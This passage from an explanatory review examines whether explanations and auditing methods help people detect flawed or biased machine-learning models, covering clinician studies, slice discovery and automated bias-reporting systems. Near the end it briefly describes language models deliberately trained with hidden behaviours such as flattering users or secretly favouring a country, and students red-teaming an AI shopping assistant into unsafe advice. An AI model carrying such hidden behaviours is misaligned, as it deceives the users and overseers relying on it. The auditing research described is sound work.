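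Adebayo and colleagues found that two images of random noise have a similarity close to zero, but Cardozo and colleagues got almost 1. The similarity index presumably depends heavily on how the software generates and scales the noise, which is another reason not to rely on its exact values.

Cardozo and colleagues propose a different test. They trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on simple pictures of shapes, to which they added a small square, a stripe or noise across the whole image. They then trained a program to judge from an explanation whether the model behind it was flawed, using 70 models of each kind for training and the other 30 of each for testing. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the explanations did not help the program tell flawed models from sound ones.

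| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Training-point ranking | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept-based | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The explanations contained information about the flaw. In the three-dimensional scenes, the program was at least 98% accurate even with heat maps of images that had no planted feature and belonged to a class unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues say people would see no obvious sign of a flaw in these maps. Training-point rankings for images without the planted feature also differed between flawed and sound models. So it is too strong to say that a program can learn nothing from these rankings unless the inspected image has the planted feature, though this may still be true of a person.

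This result helps explain why the maps in the 2022 study were only weakly similar. Flawed and sound models can produce maps that differ in ways that mean nothing to a reader. The result doesn't contradict the 2022 study's finding about people, because Cardozo and colleagues didn't test any people. Their program also had a large advantage, since it learned from 70 models with exactly the flaw it had to find. The engineer has never seen an example of the flaw, and anyone who could train 70 flawed models to teach such a program would already know about the tag.

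Choosing different images may help people more than improving the heat maps. *ViG-Bias* (2024) examined a blond-hair classifier that relied partly on the face. The classifier's heat maps overlapped the face more in cases that went against the bias in the training data. A reader who saw only typical cases would be more likely to see the hair highlighted and find nothing wrong. In the wolf experiment, two of the ten photographs went against the bias, many more than a random sample would usually include when a spurious feature is strongly tied to the label.

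### Clinicians with a biased model

Since 2023, researchers have more often studied related questions than repeated the comparison between people who were told to look for a flaw and people who were not. The largest of these studies, by Jabbour and colleagues, appeared in JAMA in 2023. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and test results, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

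Clinicians were right 73% of the time at baseline, according to a summary by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research. Three of each clinician's cases came with predictions from a deliberately biased model, which considerably reduced the clinicians' accuracy. The explanations did not help restore their accuracy, even though they highlighted irrelevant features. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80.

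Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* quotes the finding that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". However, the study mainly measured how accurate their diagnoses were, not whether they recognized the bias. Some clinicians may have noticed that the highlighted area was wrong and still trusted the prediction, as people did with the gender bias in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. The result is still discouraging, because the clinicians had expertise that most participants in other studies lacked. They were misled even though clinicians know that low bone density is not a sign of pneumonia.

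In the second part of the *DEXTER* user study, online workers read reports about classifiers trained with and without a gender bias, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each report reflected the presence or absence of bias. This design could measure both hits and false alarms. But the question told the workers what to look for, so the study does not show whether they would have noticed the bias unprompted.

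Researchers also still disagree about explanations in medicine. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reviews the objections to them before defending their value. One objection is that explanations can look reassuring even when they come from an untrained model. Another is that explanations can have their own biases, which would make a model's bias harder to detect.

A general warning may be more practical than naming a flaw, since a hospital can give one without knowing what is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings reduced how much people adopted its errors. They may have recognised bad recommendations, or they may have trusted all recommendations less. In the 2022 study, people without explanations gave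 the sound model a lower median rating when they knew about possible flaws, but their median rating for the flawed model stayed at 4.

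## What finds flaws better than reading explanations one at a time?

An explanation of one prediction can only show a flaw that affects that prediction. Ana's counterfactual mentioned gender because her score was close to the threshold, and a heat map of an untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight. Auditors can get around this by running the model on hundreds or thousands of cases and looking for patterns in the results. Three common methods need different things from the auditor:

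| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Compare error rates between groups | The right answer and the group for every case | A guess about which input is to blame |
| Change one attribute in every case | A suspect attribute, a way to change it and the ability to rerun the model | The right answers |
| Group the errors (slice discovery) | The right answers, and someone who can see what the cases in a group share | A suspect attribute or group |

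### Comparing errors between groups

An auditor runs the model on past cases with known outcomes and works out how often it is wrong for each group. The auditor needs to count the two kinds of error separately, because a lender's model may refuse many women who would have repaid or approve many who would not.

Suppose the auditor has records of 400 women and 400 men who all repaid on time. If the version of Ana's lender that penalises women's colleges would have refused 120 of the women and 60 of the men, the model's error rate is 30% for women and 15% for men. The auditor can see this gap even though gender isn't an input, as long as someone recorded gender separately.

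The gap doesn't show its cause, which could be the penalty on colleges or women having asked for larger loans. Biased repayment records can also hide a gap by making unfair refusals look correct. Sometimes the test data lack the group that would reveal the flaw. In the hand X-rays that Adebayo and colleagues described, every child who had not reached puberty had a hospital tag, so an auditor could not compare tagged and untagged young hands.

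The method has still had large effects. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru found that facial recognition systems from leading companies were significantly less accurate for women with darker skin. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) credits this finding with helping to change how developers assemble face datasets.

People without technical training can read such comparisons. When Verheyden and colleagues asked 70 people to use their dashboard to find the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice, 42 got it right. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and only four named the wrong group. Fewer seem to have known how to look for a cause. When later asked which other attributes might have influenced the bias, only ten used the page designed for that question, a diagram of how the attributes relate to each other.

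### Changing one attribute in every case

To test a suspect attribute, an auditor copies every case, changes that attribute in the copy and runs the model on both versions. With *n* cases, where *x*′ is the changed copy of *x*:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases where } f(x') \neq f(x)}{n}$$

Dodge and colleagues found their race-flip cases this way. The method works only if the auditor suspects the right attribute. To find the penalty on women's colleges, the auditor would have to suspect the college attribute.

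As with the race-flip cases, the change rate can make a real penalty look trivial. An auditor who can see the scores can instead measure the average change in score, which is six points for every applicant at Ana's original lender. The change rate can also make a harmless attribute look important, because almost any alteration flips some predictions, as changing the background did in Sixt and colleagues' model. The auditor therefore needs a control, an alteration that should not matter.

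### Ten strengths of the same shortcut

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* describes an experiment with such a control. The researchers trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Chest X-rays are taken either front-to-back, which is more common for patients who cannot stand, or back-to-front. The researchers varied how strongly the view was linked to the diagnosis in the training data, using ten levels. At the weakest level, 10% of front-to-back X-rays and 18% of back-to-front ones showed effusion. At the strongest, the figures were 0.6% and 81%, so a classifier could do very well on similar data just by recognising the view.

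An image generator then redrew each test X-ray in the other view, and the researchers counted how often the prediction changed. As a control, they mirrored, shifted or recoloured the original X-ray without changing the view.

The change rate rose almost steadily with the strength of the link (rank correlation 0.94), from 11% at the weakest to 47% at the strongest, while the rate for the control stayed flat. This is good evidence that the test measures how much a classifier relies on the view.

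An auditor would have less evidence, because they would have one classifier and one change rate instead of ten of each. At the weakest setting, 11% of predictions still changed, even though the view gave the classifier little information. The generator may cause some of these changes by altering signs of disease along with the view. When the researchers checked their generator, a separate classifier's reading of effusion matched the original diagnosis in only 73% of the X-rays redrawn in the other view, although that classifier also made mistakes.

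The paper also concludes that ordinary accuracy measures miss the shortcut, but its evidence is weaker. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with effusion above a random one without. On real X-rays, AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, but it fell as the link between view and effusion in the training X-rays grew stronger. Based on the published counts, a classifier that used only the view would have scored about 0.96 if the test X-rays had contained the strongest link. The test X-rays therefore probably had a weaker link than the training ones, so relying on the shortcut could lower AUC.

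No people took part in this test. The researchers knew to change the view because they had created the link themselves, and a program counted the results. The test therefore can't show whether a radiologist would have suspected the view.

Researchers can use the same count to check whether a repair has worked. In a separate experiment with the strongest link, adding redrawn X-rays to the training data cut the change rate from 59% to 12%. The experiment used different versions of the generator for the repair and the test, so that a classifier could not pass merely by adapting to one generator's pictures.

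### Grouping errors to suggest a cause

If nobody suspects a particular attribute, people may find one by examining the model's errors. Slice discovery software looks for groups of similar cases, called slices, that the model often gets wrong. A network first turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. The software then clusters the images, taking the model's errors into account, and displays the clusters with the highest error rates. A person then describes what the images in each cluster have in common, for example that they all show stop signs in snow.

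The method can find only flaws that cause errors in the test data. If the hospital tag always predicts the right answer in the test X-rays, relying on it causes no errors to group. The person's description is also only a hypothesis, because the model may recognise most snowy stop signs correctly.

Johnson and colleagues measured how often such hypotheses are correct. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs, without planting a flaw, and examined photographs in which it missed airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Two slice discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced 20 slices each. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more slices from randomly chosen photographs in which the network had missed the object.

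The participants were 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning or computer vision. Each saw 12 slices, with 20 photographs per slice and the model's errors marked. They did not know which method had produced each slice. For each one, they described a group of photographs on which the model did badly, selected the photographs that fitted the description and rated how hard the description was to write.

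This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each slice. To check one, the researchers used software to find photographs that might match the description, confirmed the matches by eye and calculated:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on photographs of the object} - \text{accuracy on those that match the description}$$

They counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They considered 15 matching photographs enough to check a hypothesis, and found at least that many for 136 of the 180.

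| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Only the difference in correct hypotheses between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. That difference is large, but it comes from only 20 slices per method, and three people described each slice, so one easy slice could contribute three correct hypotheses.

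Participants found slices from both programs easier to describe than random errors, but the number of photographs that fitted a hypothesis had almost no relationship with whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two programs overall.

This is probably because the software favors errors. Suppose a model misses broccoli in 15 out of 100 photographs of pizza. If the software puts those 15 in one slice, a reader will conclude that the model can't find broccoli on pizza, although it usually can. The reader would need to see the other 85 photographs to avoid this mistake. One participant wanted to retrieve more images during the task to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was".

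People also interpreted the same slice differently. For 30 of the 40 slices from the two programs, at least one of the three participants gave a different hypothesis from the others, and for 12 slices all three differed. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could benefit by discussing several hypotheses.

The study doesn't directly show that slices work better than explanations of single cases, because no group read heat maps or counterfactuals. Even a correct hypothesis identifies only where the model fails. A developer who learns that the model misses broccoli on pizza still has to find out whether the cause is the melted cheese, the small pieces or a lack of such photographs in the training data.

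### Software that writes the hypothesis

Some newer systems use a language model to describe the flaw, so the user reads a claim instead of looking for a pattern. Even a correct description may not help anyone detect the flaw, for instance if the important point is hard to pick out among several others.

*DEXTER* generates 50 pictures that a classifier assigns to a class. A language model captions them and turns the captions into a report with a verdict on whether the class is biased. The researchers tried this on two classifiers that tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One learned from photographs with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older group, and the other from balanced photographs. The system wrote a report on each age group for each classifier.

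The verdicts were broadly right. Both reports on the biased classifier mentioned gender, and both reports on the balanced one concluded that it was unbiased. But the biased classifier's report on people in their twenties discussed skin tone and facial features before mentioning a "slight focus" on men, which it said "could suggest a bias". The report on people in their fifties also criticised youthful looks, light skin and serious expressions. The researchers had planted only the gender bias, but a reader who did not know this would have had several possible biases to consider and no way to choose between them.

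One hundred online workers rated these reports from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 4.20 and 4.10 for the biased classifier's reports and 3.89 and 3.88 for the balanced classifier's. Each question told the workers whether the researchers had introduced or removed gender bias, so they already knew the answer when they rated the reports. A test of detection would show people a report without the answer and ask whether the classifier was biased and how.

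A system can also check its claims before it reports them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a system built around a language model that can generate and edit pictures and run a classifier on them. For example, SAIA might test whether a tie detector responds more strongly to ties on men by editing pictures to change the wearer and comparing the scores. After reaching a conclusion, it generates new pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and others that should score low. If the two sets' scores are too close together, it revises its conclusion and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

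The researchers tested SAIA on 130 detectors with planted flaws, such as a bus detector that responded fully only to red buses. When the flaws were strong, another language model compared SAIA's descriptions with those of three simpler systems and rated SAIA's closer to the truth 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The closer description can still be wrong, so these percentages don't show how often SAIA found the flaw.

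In a smaller test, five detectors responded fully only when two attributes were present together, and SAIA identified both attributes for four of them. Another five responded fully to either attribute alone, and SAIA identified both for only one of these. Li and colleagues think SAIA tends to stop once it has found one attribute. A developer who removed only the flaw SAIA reported could therefore leave another in place.

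SAIA also reported flaws in widely used models. It concluded that YOLOv8, trained to detect objects for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and that CLIP, which matches pictures with text, relies on classrooms to recognise teachers. The researchers checked both claims on real photographs. The average pedestrian score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one, which strongly supports the first claim, although the photographs may have differed in other ways. The average teacher score was 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without one, which is much weaker support for the second.

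Generated images can introduce their own biases. When SAIA prompted its image generator for a person wearing a tie, the generator almost always produced images of men. SAIA still found a planted preference for men, but it needed more rounds when the generator was biased in the same direction. All 130 detectors had a planted flaw, so the test does not show how often SAIA would report a flaw in a model that has none. The evaluation also did not have people read SAIA's conclusions.

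### People with and without auditing tools

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) measured what AI tools add to people's own efforts. They asked 71 students, most of whom had never done this kind of testing, to provoke bad answers, such as unsafe advice, from an AI shopping assistant. This is a different task from finding a spurious feature. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI tools, in either order. One tool suggested messages to send, one judged whether the assistant had failed and one drafted a report.

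The average share of messages that provoked a failure rose from 4.0% without the tools to 14.2% with them. Thirty students did better with the tools and six did worse. The other 35 provoked no failures either way, so the tools did not reliably make up for inexperience.

The tools helped people provoke failures, but apparently made them less careful about checking whether each failure was real. By the study's measure, 51 of the 310 messages that students sent with the tools provoked a failure. The judging tool reported a failure for 275. Unless it used a much looser standard, at least 224 of these were false alarms. Students still recorded the same type of failure as the tool in 264 of the 275 cases. Some complained that the tool reported too much, but students overall submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking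 about it".

*AuditBench* (2026) used AI agents instead of people to look for behaviours that researchers had planted in 56 language models, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country. The agents questioned each model and tried to name its behaviour. They did best with tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs. How well each tool worked depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

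Park and colleagues compared people with and without tools, and *AuditBench* compares tools on a different task, so neither shows whether adding a person to a tool helps. Ye and colleagues compared experts to a language model, but only at reading training data. None of these studies gave the same flawed models to people alone, people with tools, and tools alone.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

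Changing an attribute in every case can test whether it affects a model, but someone has to suspect that attribute first. The best argument for keeping explanations is that they can raise such suspicions. In work by DeGrave and colleagues, an explanation suggested that a pink tint affected skin-cancer classifiers, and a test across many cases confirmed it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues exposed a flaw in a question-answering model in the same way.

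Using explanations this way also changes which ones are worth having, because a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to run a test, but people won't test for a flaw they don't suspect. In Sixt and colleagues' experiment, counterfactual pictures led to more hits than a plain grid of images, but also to more false alarms. Measuring how consistently each suspected attribute changed the model's score would remove most of the false alarms, and the counterfactual pictures would then do slightly better than the grid.

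The students who looked for planted words in film reviews could do both steps, since they could type in text and see the model's prediction. They tried far more inputs and found far more of the planted words when they could get ideas from highlighting. This is the most direct evidence that a good explanation helps people decide what to test, although the study had no group without an explanation.

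Researchers have begun to judge explanations of language models by similar tests. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments to check explanations of a language model's behaviour. It also measures whether an interpretability tool improves another AI system's predictions. The paper warns that a tool's success with planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

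Some hypotheses are hard to test, including most of the dermatologists'. Johnson and colleagues had to set aside 44 of their 180 hypotheses because they lacked matching photographs, and the rare groups missing from a test set may be the ones a model treats worst. An explanation must also first make someone suspicious. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, blinded participants who rated dog-breed classifiers seldom became suspicious enough to reject a flawed one.
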